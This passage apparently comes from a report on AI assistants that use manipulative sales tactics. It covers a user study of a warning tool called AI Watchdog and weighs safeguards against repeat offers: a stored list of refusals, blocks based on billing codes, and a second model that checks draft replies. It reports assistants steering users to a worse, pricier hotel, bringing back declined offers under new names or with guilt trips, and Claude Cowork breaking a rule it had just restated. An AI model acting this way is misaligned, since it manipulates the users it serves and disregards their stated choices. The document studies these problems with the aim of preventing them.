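| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that participants could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning made a statistically reliable difference compared with no protection. The clearest example was a choice between two hotels, in which the assistant praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the unprotected participants chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings.

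The two warning groups didn't differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that making people write a reply spoils the warning. With 30 people in each group, it could also have been too small to detect a real benefit from the briefings. The warnings apparently changed what people chose, but they didn't make participants any more likely to flag manipulative messages or to report afterwards that they had noticed manipulation.

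In the dismissible group, the warning tool caught about nine of the ten scripted patterns on average and gave about four more warnings where the script had none. Almost a third of its roughly 13 warnings in 28 replies were therefore probably false alarms. Participants may have become wary of the assistant's advice, good or bad. The reported results can't rule this out, because they cover only the choices that followed a scripted dark pattern.

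Thirteen interruptions in a session of 30 to 40 minutes come close to nagging, even if each one is meant to help. In daily use, people might start dismissing the dog without reading its messages. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier research in which repeated security warnings lost their effect this way.

The experiment didn't include offers that users had already refused, and the prototype would have trouble recognising them. Its classifier, the model that triggers the dog's bark, processes one user message and one reply at a time. If the woman refused the paid plan ten messages ago, the classifier gets only the latest exchange, where the offer looks like a friendly suggestion at the end of an answer about electricity. It would also need her earlier refusals.

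That information would reveal a great deal about her. The prototype sent conversations to a server run by the researchers, who argue that a finished version should run on the user's own device. They point out that a company with access to the same data could use it to find the people easiest to steer.

### Keeping a list of refusals

A chat product could store refusals outside the conversation, so that shortening the history wouldn't erase them. If the woman declined the paid plan, the software would save an entry such as "Paid plan, declined 3 March, too expensive; reopen if she asks or the price falls." It would then give the model the list of refusals with every later message.

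A list shown to the model helps only if the model follows it. In the phone-agent experiment, reminders of rejected changes reduced repetition but didn't end it, and Claude Cowork broke a rule it had just restated. Training methods such as Intent-OPSD, or a standing rule that treats "done" as a normal way to finish, might make the list more effective, but nobody has tested either with such a list.

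For anything the company sells, ordinary software can block repeat offers as well as remind the model of the refusal. "Savings Guard" and the paid plan presumably share a billing code, so the software could block both after one refusal, whatever the assistant calls them. A backup or a postponed bug fix has no billing code, so a second model would have to judge whether each draft reply proposes something on the list.

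| Measure | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusals given to the model | Offers that return because the refusal has dropped out of the history | Offers the model makes despite the list |
| Block based on billing codes | The same product under a new name | A monthly version with its own code, and proposals that aren't for sale |
| Second model that checks drafts | Renamed ideas and smaller versions | Selective facts that make an old offer look new |
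| Waiting period | Three offers in three replies | An offer that returns on the day the period ends |
| Limit on unrequested offers | A stream of new suggestions | A single guilt trip |
| "Don't suggest this again" button | Doubt about whether silence was a refusal | Refusals that people type without pressing the button |

All of these measures except the list and the button could also suppress a message the user needs. A block on backup offers shouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning the tax records. It is probably safest to let such a warning through with its reason and record it, so that the company can check later whether the reason was real. A company that wants to sell more could still label its offers as warnings, so someone outside the sales team should do the checking.

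The list can also be wrong. If the software records "no paid plans" when the woman refused only this one, she may never hear about a cheaper plan she would have liked. She should be able to see, correct and delete each entry. A switch for follow-up suggestions isn't an adequate substitute, because it would turn off welcome suggestions along with the one she refused.

Some refusals on the list will be sensitive, such as a declined crisis line or debt plan, so the company should use the list only to hold back offers. If a user clears her chat history for privacy and that deletes the list too, the assistant may repeat offers she has already declined, so the product should ask her once whether she wants to keep the list.
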